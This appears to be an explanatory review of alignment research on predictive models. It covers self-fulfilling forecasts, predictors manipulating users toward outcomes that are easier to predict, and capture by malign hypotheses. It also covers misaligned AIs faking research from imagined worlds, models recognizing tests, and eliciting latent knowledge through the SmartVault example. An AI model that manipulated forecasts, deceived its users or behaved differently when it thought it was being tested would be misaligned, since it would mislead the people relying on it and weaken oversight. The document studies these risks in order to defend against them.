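*Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output as accurate as possible and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. Myopia would stop a predictor from simplifying the world to improve its future scores, but not from forecasting a bank run with certainty when the forecast itself would cause the run, because that forecast earns the best score on the current question.

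People can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take in response. Because each forecast assumes a particular action, announcing it no longer changes the predicted outcome by changing how people react, but the predictor can still influence which action they choose. Hudson gives an example with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a quarter of the time. An honest predictor leads people to choose the better action and has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If it instead claims that this action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, people choose the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

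Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting the average of the others' scores from each predictor's own. An easier question raises every predictor's score equally, so none gains by steering people towards it. If every predictor knows the true probabilities and people judge each action by its most favourable forecast, then in every equilibrium (where no predictor gains by changing its report alone) people choose the action they really prefer and receive honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can do this without building in a preference for particular outcomes. In an experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, training with these scores prevented manipulation and reduced it in models that had already learned to manipulate.

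Joint scoring would not remove capture, because two predictors with the same captured prior would make the same false predictions. Predictors with different priors might contradict each other, but they would lack the shared knowledge that Hudson's proof assumes.

### Telling the failures apart

Two banks each have a forecast of a 90 percent chance of a run. Bank A is the newspaper's bank, where a benign predictor has settled on the high fixed point. Bank B's depositors have full insurance and ignore forecasts, so the chance of a run is 5 percent whatever anyone publishes. Malign agents have captured Bank B's predictor because they want the regulator to send its emergency staff there and leave another bank unguarded.

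Users can hide the output, or ask what would happen if nobody read it, as they do with a counterfactual oracle. The forecast for Bank A then falls to 5 percent, because the predictor no longer accounts for readers' reactions. The forecast for Bank B can stay at 90 percent if the agents expect the regulator to see it anyway. A fall to 5 percent does not prove that the predictor is benign, since malign agents who expect no readers have no reason to lie.

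Users can also change the prior while the readers stay the same. If the new prior gives malign hypotheses little weight, the forecast for Bank B falls to 5 percent. At Bank A, 90 percent remains a fixed point under any prior. But the new predictor might settle on 10 percent, because the starting point can determine which fixed point training reaches. A change in the forecast for Bank A therefore does not prove that the old predictor was captured.

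Outcomes are another clue. After a forecast of 90 percent, banks like A have runs 90 percent of the time and banks like B only 5 percent, so the absence of a run is 9.5 times as likely at a bank like B. But ordinary errors also produce false forecasts, and a captured forecast can be true.

The hardest thing to judge is whose interests a forecast serves. A predictor selected for accuracy favours predictable outcomes, no matter who benefits from them. Forecasts that repeatedly helped the same party would be suspicious, especially where another available forecast would have scored better. A single case is weak evidence, because someone may profit from a bank run that nobody intended.

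| Test | Self-fulfilling forecast, Bank A | Captured forecast, Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | Falls to 5 percent | Can stay at 90 percent |
| Change the prior, keep the readers | 90 percent remains a fixed point | Can fall to 5 percent |
| See how often a run follows | 90 percent of the time | 5 percent of the time |
| Ask whose ends it serves | Possibly nobody's | The malign agents' |

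### When a captured forecast comes true

Malign agents might also want Bank A to fail. They wouldn't have to make a false forecast, because forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would both be accurate. They would only have to get the predictor to choose the higher fixed point, 90 percent.

Suppose the predictor forecasts whether a run will happen at a different bank like A each month. Its ordinary hypothesis gives a run a probability of 10 percent, its malign hypothesis gives 90 percent, and neither accounts for the effect of the forecast. If the malign hypothesis starts with 75 percent of the weight, the combined forecast is 70 percent, and runs happen 71.8 percent of the time. Each run multiplies the malign hypothesis's odds by 9, and each month without a run divides them by 9, so on average the odds grow and the forecast rises toward 90 percent. If the malign hypothesis starts with 25 percent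 of the weight, the forecast is 30 percent, runs happen 24.6 percent of the time, and the ordinary hypothesis gains weight on average instead. The tipping point is a malign weight of about 52 percent.

Checking answers usually weakens a malign hypothesis, but here each run that the forecast helps to cause strengthens it. The commenter who described the learner with outcomes A and B likewise said that a treacherous prediction strengthens the hypothesis behind it if it makes itself true.

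The limit on a predictor's total error doesn't restrict this kind of influence either. A forecast at either fixed point matches the true probability, so choosing between them adds no excess loss. If ten such choices come up, agents who control the predictor can pick any of the 1,024 combinations without getting closer to the limit.

In his comments on *Formal inner alignment prospectus*, John Wentworth describes an acausal trade that gives malign agents weight in a similar way. An agent in the real world produces a specific string of bits, and an agent inside one of the predictor's hypotheses gains weight by predicting it perfectly. In return, the second agent manipulates the predictor's users to help the first. Wentworth considers self-fulfilling prophecies a simpler example of the same problem, because in both cases something in the environment makes the manipulation possible.

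Bank A would need both remedies. If the users remove the malign hypothesis, the high fixed point remains, and a benign predictor could reach it by accident. If they ask only about a world in which nobody reads the forecast, the forecast can no longer make itself true by causing a bank run, but the malign agents can still give a false answer.

### What a track record can reveal

A long record of accurate forecasts is evidence that a predictor doesn't keep making false ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecasts left people better off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning no efficient test can tell them apart. A perfect record at Bank A could therefore come from a harmless forecast of 10 percent, a forecast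 of 90 percent reached by accident, or a forecast of 90 percent that malign agents chose.

A poor record can mislead people too. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) gives the example of a teacher who warns students that they will fail. If the warning makes them study harder and pass, it looks false, and after too many such warnings the teacher gets a reputation for false alarms. People who keep only the predictors with the best records may therefore discard the ones whose warnings work.

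Users learn more if they publish a random subset of the forecasts and compare the results. Suppose a predictor gives each of 200 similar banks a 90 percent chance of a run if its forecast is published, and the newspaper publishes the forecasts for a random 100 of them. If 90 of those banks have runs but only 5 of the others do, publication probably caused most of the runs. If about 5 banks in each group have runs, the forecasts were wrong and publication made little difference. Such an experiment is acceptable only when the stakes are low, and it can't show who chose the high fixed point.

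Users could make that choice themselves by asking the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement and then picking one. As another precaution, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. Full deposit insurance could create that situation at Bank A by removing depositors' reason to withdraw. A captured predictor could still lie about what an announcement would cause, but its false answers to recurring questions would begin to count against it.

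## Generative models conditioned on counterfactual worlds

Users who ask about counterfactual worlds avoid some self-fulfilling predictions, because publishing a forecast can't change a world that never existed. They can also ask for work that the real world has not produced. Several alignment researchers have proposed getting such work from a language model by writing the opening of a document from a world where people spent decades or centuries on a hard problem, then having the model continue it.

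The proposal treats the model as a predictor of the world, not just of text. According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), a generative model models a prior over worlds and returns those that satisfy a condition, weighted by how likely they are, whereas an agent acts on preferences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the model's training data to the output of a camera. People write about events, websites publish the text, and a developer's software collects and filters it. A model that predicts this output well needs some representation of the events behind it, because what people write depends on what happens around them. A prompt then acts as an observation. The model infers what sort of world would have produced this text and continues the text accordingly.

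### A textbook from the year 4000

Adam Jermyn explored the idea in a 2022 post, *Conditioning Generative Models*. His first prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who is about to give an interview. The model might continue as a helpful expert, an overconfident human or a misaligned AI playing along. To exclude the overconfident human, the user can add that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven researchers have confirmed her solutions. A misaligned AI that had taken over the world could have faked those checks, so Jermyn would start the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them himself.

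Jermyn suggests exposing a misaligned Alice by adding a temptation to the prompt. For example, a desperate country might promise its weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps it destroy an enemy. A misaligned AI should accept, and the user can then ask the model what happened next. He concedes that this would miss an AI that steers people towards its goals so gently that they think the choice was theirs.

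Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes a different history, in which humanity bans research on machine learning in 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spends 2 percent of its GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, and others spend a century checking it. The model's task is to write the textbook. Jermyn would have it write several, from slightly different histories, and compare them.

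A commenter replied that such a history is so improbable that the most likely explanation may be an AI that took over early and staged it so that people in our world would copy its text. The commenter based this on the malign universal prior, and Jermyn answered that a language model gets its prior from training data and has no reason to favour short descriptions. His answer addresses the universal prior but not the rest of the objection, because a model can assign low probability to two thousand years of patient cooperation, and some probability to a scheming AI, without favouring short programs.

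Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate any of this history, since AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without simulating how it folds. If so, the model might produce something that reads like a textbook without working out the research, and the result would probably be useless rather than malign.

### Two malign explanations for one paper

Suppose a prompt contains the web address of a research forum, a date in 2050, a title announcing a full solution to the alignment problem, and several admiring reviews. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways the continuation could serve a misaligned AI.

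In the first, the model infers that a misaligned AI wrote the paper to manipulate whoever asks a predictor for it, and continues with its best guess at what that AI would say. The training data need not contain any text by such an AI, because the model only has to represent the possibility that one wrote the paper. The model also does not have to be superintelligent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that person's advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious danger.

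This makes the proposal least reliable when people need it most. If misaligned AI is unlikely to exist by 2050, the paper probably has a human author, but then the world was fairly safe anyway.

GPT-3.5, an early model, showed a harmless version of the inference. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors had it write an essay on the future of AI and then complete the words "This article was written by". It answered "an AI writer". When those words came before the essay, it named someone called Sophia. The essay may have led the model to infer that the author was an AI. However, developers had already fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

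In the second case, the model assigns a high probability to being in a simulation run by a misaligned AI, and predicts what that AI would show it next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this anthropic capture.

A misaligned author matters only for documents that an AI might have written or influenced, and a user can make it less likely by describing a world without advanced AI. A simulator calls for a different remedy because it could falsify any document, even a weather report, and could just as easily show the model a world without AI. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that the model cannot consider the possibility that its whole world is a simulation, so the paper's calculations cover only the misaligned author.

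### Making a misaligned author less likely

The most direct strategy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is absent or late. The prompt could mention the loss of the world's chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. Such a world doesn't have to be desirable. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that the researchers there only have to write down a solution to alignment, even if they could never use it themselves.

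An AI that already exists could still fake such news, and the effect of conditioning on it depends on the model's probabilities rather than the user's. If the model represents international politics well enough to assign nuclear war an extremely low probability, reports of such a war may point to a manipulative AI even though the user finds them plausible.

Asking a model to predict the past would lower the chance that such an AI already exists in the world it predicts. Developers could train a model only on text from before some date and ask it about the years between then and now. The model would have less data, though, and could offer only what people might have achieved by now. If it were also trained on recent text, its data would show that no nuclear war happened in 2020, and it might treat a report of one as fiction or deception. A model that assumes its own existence might also predict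 events that lead to its creation in every counterfactual past.

Users can also choose an earlier date, which leaves less time for a misaligned AI to appear. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that one takes over and then fakes whatever the user asked for. The chance of this is about 18 percent over ten years and almost 100 percent over a thousand, so a textbook requested from the year 4000 would almost certainly be fake.

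But an early date helps only if the user also asks for less. Suppose that, if no such AI appears, researchers have a 10 percent chance of solving alignment within 30 years and a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it within one. A solution dated 30 years ahead then has about an 89 percent chance of coming from the AI, and one dated a year ahead has a 99.5 percent chance. If the user instead asks for a year of ordinary progress, which researchers would have a 50 percent chance of making, the chance that it comes from the AI falls to about 4 percent.

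It is also unclear whether language models predict the future at all. In informal tests, GPT-3.5 often judged a newspaper article inauthentic if it was dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same article with an earlier date. Its judgments were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and his co-authors weakly favour the explanation that the model treated text from the future as fiction. Developers could train a model on text in chronological order, or attach genuine dates and web addresses to the text. Either should make the model better at forecasting the future, which would also expose it to whatever AIs the future contains.

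Another option is to ask for work by less capable authors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests predicting a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. The work from a long series of one person's best days could be very useful, and nothing about it would suggest that an AI wrote it. This approach is limited to roughly what a group of very capable people could do in perfect conditions over about five years. Beyond that, the most likely author is an AI, so Hubinger and his co-authors don't expect the method to work for arbitrarily capable models. They hope work below that limit would be enough to align the next generation.

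Even a human author can behave strangely in an unlikely situation. If a company uses a model to predict how Bill Gates would answer questions about running the company, the predicted Gates might work out what his answers are for and conclude that he is in a simulation, and nobody knows what he would say then.

Dividing a problem into smaller predictions, each covering a short period, keeps every condition fairly probable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* estimates that if each prediction independently has a probability p of imitating a misaligned AI, users can make about 1/p predictions (100 if p is 1 percent) before they should expect one to do so. The method also rules out most forms of amplification, because they train a model on its own outputs, which gives it more reason to expect an AI author. If the model imitated a misaligned AI in one round, it could learn from that output in later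 rounds.

The prompt can also describe a world in which any advanced AI is probably aligned, for example because every major laboratory has adopted a safer method and checks its models thoroughly. This helps if a prompt meant to exclude AI fails to do so. Using it as the main strategy requires knowing which methods are safer. If the model assigns no probability to a method working, it will treat reports of the method's success as mistakes or manipulation. Users could instead ask the model how to condition it safely, which asks for less than a full solution to alignment, but they would still have to trust the author of the answer.

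Whether any of this is better than simply attempting the research depends on the model's prior. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares a plan's chance x of succeeding in reality with the chance of an honest answer from the model, nx/(nx + 1 − n), where n is again the prior probability that no manipulator is present. The model does better when

x < 2 − 1/n

With n at 0.9, the model gives an honest answer about 47 percent of the time for a plan that would succeed 10 percent of the time in reality. Using the model is better than real research for any plan with less than an 89 percent chance of success. With n at 0.6 that threshold falls to 33 percent, and at 0.5 or below the model is never better. The comparison assumes that the real world contains no manipulative AI and that a manipulated answer is as bad as a failed plan. If a failed plan would leave time for another attempt,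 real research looks better than it does in this comparison.

All these precautions also depend on the user. Someone who asks about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, could receive a manipulative answer even if they didn't ask for anything impressive.

### Keeping the predictor tied to its training data

None of these prompts can rule out a simulator, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes changing what the model predicts. One kind of model assumes a fixed camera, or source of data, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". This model has no reason to predict what a simulator would show, because a simulated website is not one of the real websites. Another kind, which the paper calls a general inductor, considers every process that might have produced its data, as the universal prior does. It has reason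 to predict a simulator's output if it assigns the highest probability to a simulator being the source of its data.

This blocks the simulator but not the misaligned author, who can post on a real website. A camera that stops in 2022 also can't show a paper from 2050, so developers would have to teach the model to extend the camera's dates past 2022 without considering simulated versions of the sites.

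Nobody knows how to make training produce a model with a fixed camera. A general inductor may well be simpler, because it works out the source of its data and doesn't need a built-in description of the camera. The two might also make the same predictions throughout training. A model might not spend capacity on simulators, since thinking about them doesn't improve its training score. But if it learns a very general method of searching for explanations, its search will include the simulation hypothesis. Hubinger and his co-authors conclude that being confident about this will probably require interpretability tools.

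Another option is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns to predict a data-collection process that never records AI output. This addresses the risk that the model predicts what a misaligned AI would write, but a few missed documents could keep the model from learning this, and an AI could still persuade humans to write what it wants.

### How well the picture fits current models

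The proposal assumes that the finished system is still a predictor. In 2023 Hubinger and his co-authors thought this plausible but uncertain for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that such training leaves the model a predictor and only conditions it on a statement such as "the following text is helpful".

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives some support to this idea because it has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward term as the likelihood. If training reached this optimum exactly, the result would be the original predictor updated on an observation, and a weaker penalty would make the update stronger.

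Real training may not work like conditioning. The original model contains machinery for predicting people who plan, and reinforcement learning could turn that machinery into a planner that chooses the model's own outputs. The network might also encode a simple goal more easily than a complicated condition. Fine-tuned models already often depart from exact conditioning by producing a much narrower range of outputs. Even if the hypothesis is true, users can't be sure which condition they got, because a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

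The picture has probably become less accurate since 2023. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports that leading laboratories now commonly use reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers and further training aimed at reasoning. Such training rewards a model for solving the problem, even if no human would have written the solution that way. If it produces an agent with its own goals, a careful prompt offers little protection, and a malign prior is no longer the main danger. The picture still fits a model that has only been pretrained, and it fits a fine-tuned model to the extent that habits from pretraining survive.

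Developers also go against the proposal by training current assistants to present themselves as AI systems, whereas Hubinger and his co-authors wanted models to predict only humans. They recognized that a model predicting a human assistant will claim to be human if someone asks, and one of their suggestions was to have a second model rewrite the answers as if they came from an AI. An ordinary assistant's prompt already identifies the author as an AI, so the concern is how the model expects that AI to behave, not whether it will infer an AI author.

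### How pretraining text affects behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining text about AI changes this expectation. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The first model received ordinary text. The second received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 percent of the web text. The other two received ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

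The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles. The other 1,503 questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents.

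| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Mostly removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Stories about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new topics, and they worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Stories about bad behaviour had a small effect, which did not carry over.

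Much of the benefit survived further training on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because its bad behaviour was easier for later training to target. Adding the text about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding it throughout. The models trained on this text scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

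These results support one step in the argument about misaligned authors, which is that a model's behaviour as an AI depends partly on what it has read about AIs. They don't show that a model will infer a hidden AI behind a paper that seems to have human authors, since the prompt stated that the assistant was an AI. The misaligned answers also don't indicate capture, because they could have occurred without an agent inside a hypothesis choosing them to influence anyone.

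Tice and colleagues also could not afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds, and their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. They did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the effect might be smaller in a leading 2026 model.

Adding stories about good AIs to the training data is similar to describing a world with aligned AI in the prompt. Adding such stories may work less well on a more capable predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model trained on filtered data may learn to predict the filter. Similarly, a capable model might learn that developers add encouraging stories to training data, without changing its predictions about how AIs really behave.

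### Recognizing a test

Some models form hypotheses about their own situation. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research on models that recognize when they are in training, and some models can also tell that a prompt is probably a test. In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* anticipated a similar problem, in which a model given a very unlikely observation may conclude that it is reading a prompt and not a real document. It might then continue the prompt as a person would, which is useless but not malign.

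A model's ability to recognize a test is not evidence of capture. Developers test models, and tests often look artificial, so a good predictor should detect them. The hypothesis "this is a test" also doesn't involve an agent who chooses the model's predictions to mislead the people relying on them. A model might behave better when it recognizes a test because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar settings, or to protect a goal it has learned. Neither explanation requires a malign prior. To find capture, researchers would have to show that a model gave a false answer because it predicted that a simulator would make that answer come true.

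Test recognition weakens one reason for optimism, that a model might never use capacity to infer where its inputs come from. A model that recognizes tests already does this for its prompts, but inferring that all its training data came from a simulator would be a much larger step.

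## Eliciting latent knowledge from a predictor that may be malign

When a language model continues a document from an imagined world, its users can judge the result only by reading it. The model may represent facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the author was lying. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. A solution would let users ask a predictor whether to trust its forecast. But if malign agents have captured the predictor, they may hold the relevant knowledge, or the predictor's own representation of the facts may be wrong.

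### A prior that people would endorse

Christiano came to this problem by thinking about priors. In 2020 he argued that nobody would deliberately choose the implicit prior in a neural network's training, because it depends on technical details such as a penalty on large weights. In *Learning the prior* (2020), he notes that none of these details comes close to the beliefs of a person who has learned from the same data.

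He considers this a safety problem as well as a waste of data, because agents inside a hypothesis can outpredict the other hypotheses by using a better prior than the system's. His remedy is to give the system a prior that such agents can't improve on, as in his proposal to take a better prior from HCH. *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines the argument more critically.

People already have a fairly good prior, but they can't read billions of examples. Christiano therefore proposes searching for a background text z, perhaps a few pages long, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. The search maximizes

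log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the examples x and their labels y. P_H(z) is the probability that people give the text before they see any data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they would give the label if they accepted the text as true. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time, and models trained to imitate these judgments let the search try many texts. Christiano compares the human to the programming language of a universal prior and z to the program.

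*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them don't know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. A network might learn to identify huskies by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture, and would then misclassify the huskies on grass.

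Here are some invented scores, in bits, for 100 labelled photographs. People give each correct label a probability of 90 percent after reading the first, second or fourth text, and 50 percent after reading the third.

| Background text | Human prior | log₂ prior | log₂ likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy and look like wolves | 1 in 100 | −6.6 | −15.2 | −21.8 |
| Huskies are pictures with white at the bottom | 1 in 100,000 | −16.6 | −15.2 | −31.8 |
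| Huskies are small and have long ears | 1 in 100 | −6.6 | −100 | −106.6 |
| Distant simulators choose the labels | 1 in a trillion | −39.9 | −15.2 | −55.1 |

The first text scores 10 bits higher than the one about white pixels, which means odds of about 1,000 to 1, although both fit the data equally well. People then use the higher-scoring text to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns from this sample to label the rest as they would. The people generalize from snow to grass when they apply the text, and the model doesn't have to because its sample comes from the same collection as the photographs it labels.

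### How a malign text could win

The text about simulators starts 33 bits behind the honest text, so an openly malign hypothesis does badly under a human prior. But that penalty is fixed, and better predictions can outweigh it. If the text about simulators led people to give each correct label a probability of 95 percent instead of 90, it would gain 0.078 bits per photograph and overtake the honest text after about 426 photographs. The human prior protects users only if the search finds an honest text that predicts about as well as its rivals. Christiano therefore requires the method to predict at least as well as a network trained directly on the data.

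A few pages of text are not enough to match a large network. Christiano considers a text of trillions of words that exists only implicitly, as a model that can output any word of it on request. Nobody would read the whole text. Instead, two AI systems would debate what it implies for a given question and quote small passages to a human judge. If two versions of the text differ only in a passage that bears only on a question nobody has asked yet, they fit all past data equally well. The choice between them then depends on how plausible people find the passage, and a false claim about transistors may sound as plausible as a true one.

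If only the score guided the search, nothing would favor the false passage. The danger is that the search relies on neural networks. One commenter on *Learning the prior* asked how a system whose own prior may be malign could learn a safe one. Agents who can influence the system's beliefs would want the learned prior to serve them too, and would try to make it look harmless under any inspection.

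Another commenter worried that z might contain coded patterns that improve the imitating model's predictions without informing any human. Christiano replied that such patterns wouldn't increase the model's reward, because training rewards it for matching human judgments rather than the data. His reply addresses one incentive to hide messages, but not the case where agents already control the imitating model.

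Random sampling doesn't exclude such agents either. In an example from the same discussion, a model learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions drawn from the same pool. Its chance of giving a catastrophic answer to any one question is 1/(10N). If N is 1,000, the model has about a 90 percent chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality. He regards rare failures as a separate problem for something like adversarial training, but thinks people first need enough knowledge to tell good behaviour from bad.

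Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the network without knowing how it detects ears. Similarly, a blind person could use a working ear detector but would struggle with instructions for analysing an image pixel by pixel. The human prior would also cover the annotations. If someone had labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, the predictions might be just as good, but people could notice that it fires without any contribution from ears, tail or fur.

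Annotated networks may be necessary. Christiano later wrote that z would probably have to look a lot like a trained network's own weights to compete with that network. People would then have everything the network had learned, but might not be able to read it.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this difficulty with an AI that operates the locks, sensors and other machinery of the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people.

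Some of these sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage would look good in both cases, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing the fake or the picture somewhere.

ARC's basic proposal is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, hoping it will answer just as honestly when they can't tell.

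Two reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. Their reports differ only when people can't tell what happened, as with a well-made fake.

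More cases of the same kind can't separate the two hypotheses, because they agree on all past data. If people sometimes mislabel training cases, the human simulator even does better than the other hypothesis, because it reproduces the mistakes.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works however the predictor thinks. They structure the search as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where it produces a dishonest reporter. The builder may ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the story is consistent, the builder has to propose another strategy, even if the story is unlikely.

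They defend this standard on practical grounds. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail with little warning soon after they become able to. Two people can also play many rounds on paper in the time it would take to test one strategy on a real system.

The table gives some of the rounds.

| The builder's strategy | The breaker's world |
|---|---|
| A human operator tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened | The reporter reasons with all the concepts people have, more thoroughly than any observer, but still misses what only the AI understands |
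| AI assistants first teach people more about the world | Training a network acquires some knowledge far more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
| People adopt the best world model a search can find, as in imitative generalization | The best model has no part that corresponds to a diamond |
| Training favours simple reporters | The predictor's model is so large that translating it takes a longer program than simulating a human |
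| Training favours fast reporters | Human reasoning takes less computation to imitate than the predictor's model takes to read |
| Training penalizes answers that don't fit together across cases | The reporter works out which answers will look consistent |

Some of the breaker's worlds are more damaging than others. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training cases might still make honesty the fastest strategy. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

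Under the rules, the breaker may propose a world in which a malign hypothesis dominates the predictor. The breaker needs only a coherent possibility, so the dispute over how much weight such hypotheses carry doesn't matter here. The builder could still challenge the story's details, for instance by asking how the agents inside the hypothesis would learn about the vault.

But the breaker also has to show that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew the right one. In the ordinary vault story, the evidence of knowledge is the predictor's correct forecast of the footage. A malign predictor may forecast false footage on the decisive occasion. Christiano and colleagues list several signs of knowledge, including that representing the fact helped the model predict well on that input. This sign is missing when a predictor deliberately gets the footage wrong. They don't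 treat the sign as essential, though, so judging the case depends on where the truth might be represented.

### What "the diamond" means to a predictor that expects simulators

Suppose no agent is lying, and the predictor sincerely believes that a simulator produces its observations. It gives this hypothesis 97 percent of the weight and an ordinary vault 3 percent. Someone proposes a plan that would, in reality, let a thief take the diamond. The ordinary hypothesis gives the diamond a 1 percent chance of being in the vault afterwards. The simulation hypothesis gives it 99 percent, because the simulators want people to adopt the plan. A perfectly honest reporter combines the two:

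0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

The users still lose the diamond even though they have solved ELK, because an honest reporter reports the predictor's beliefs, and those beliefs are wrong about the real vault.

The 99 percent also assumes that a simulation can contain a diamond. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar mismatch, in which people who attribute influenza to miasma, or bad air, question an AI that models the disease in terms of viruses. In their view, if ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should say that it was not miasma. By this standard, an object that behaves like a diamond in a detailed simulation can count as the diamond.

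The simulators might instead produce only the camera's images, with no vault behind them. If the predictor models the world this way, an honest reporter would always have to answer that there is no diamond. But people train the reporter on easy cases and label the answer "yes" whenever they are sure the diamond is there. These labels would all be wrong according to the predictor's model, so training would penalize the honest reporter on the easiest questions and favour a human simulator, which reports what people believe. Such a predictor therefore makes ELK harder.

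Asking why the camera shows a diamond may help. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to distinguish the ordinary explanation, that nothing happened to the diamond and the camera recorded it, from other explanations of the same footage. One alternative they list is that the data don't come from the camera at all. A reporter that could identify this alternative would reveal that the predictor's model of the world included simulators, and users would learn of the capture before relying on a forecast. However, training would again penalize this reporter, because people would label the ordinary explanation as correct.

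Users could also ask what will happen to the diamond assuming that the camera and the vault are real. In the example, the honest answer is 1 percent. This would undo the capture if the reporter can distinguish the hypotheses and the predictor still computes what the ordinary one implies. An ideal Bayesian mixture computes the implications of every hypothesis, but a network might compute only those of the dominant one. The reporter must also interpret "real" as the users mean it, which raises the same difficulty as telling a predictor to ignore simulators.

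### When an agent inside the predictor knows the truth

In the other case, the agents in a malign hypothesis know that the thief will succeed, but they predict that the diamond will be safe anyway. The predictor then represents the truth, but the reporter would have to find it in the agents' minds.

Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such cases aside and concentrate on what they call ontology identification, in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model of the world and the only problem is matching its concepts to human ones. They discuss predictors that contain optimizers or learning processes in an appendix, because they think a solution for these harder cases would probably build on one for the simpler case. They couldn't say whether ontology identification accounts for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

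The appendix shows why an inner mind needs separate treatment. If the predictor trains a smaller model while working on a question, that model has latent knowledge too, and the reporter has to train an inner reporter to extract it. The outer reporter could train the inner one to be honest or to give answers that people would believe. The second option can score just as well and may be easier, so training the outer reporter to be honest does not automatically make the inner one honest.

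Human concepts can also differ enormously from an agent's. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, the same grid of cells that Xu used for the universal prior. The inhabitants see only the number of live cells in large blocks and speak of objects such as gliders, patterns of five cells that move diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. For large enough objects, a preference for simple reporters favours the human simulator.

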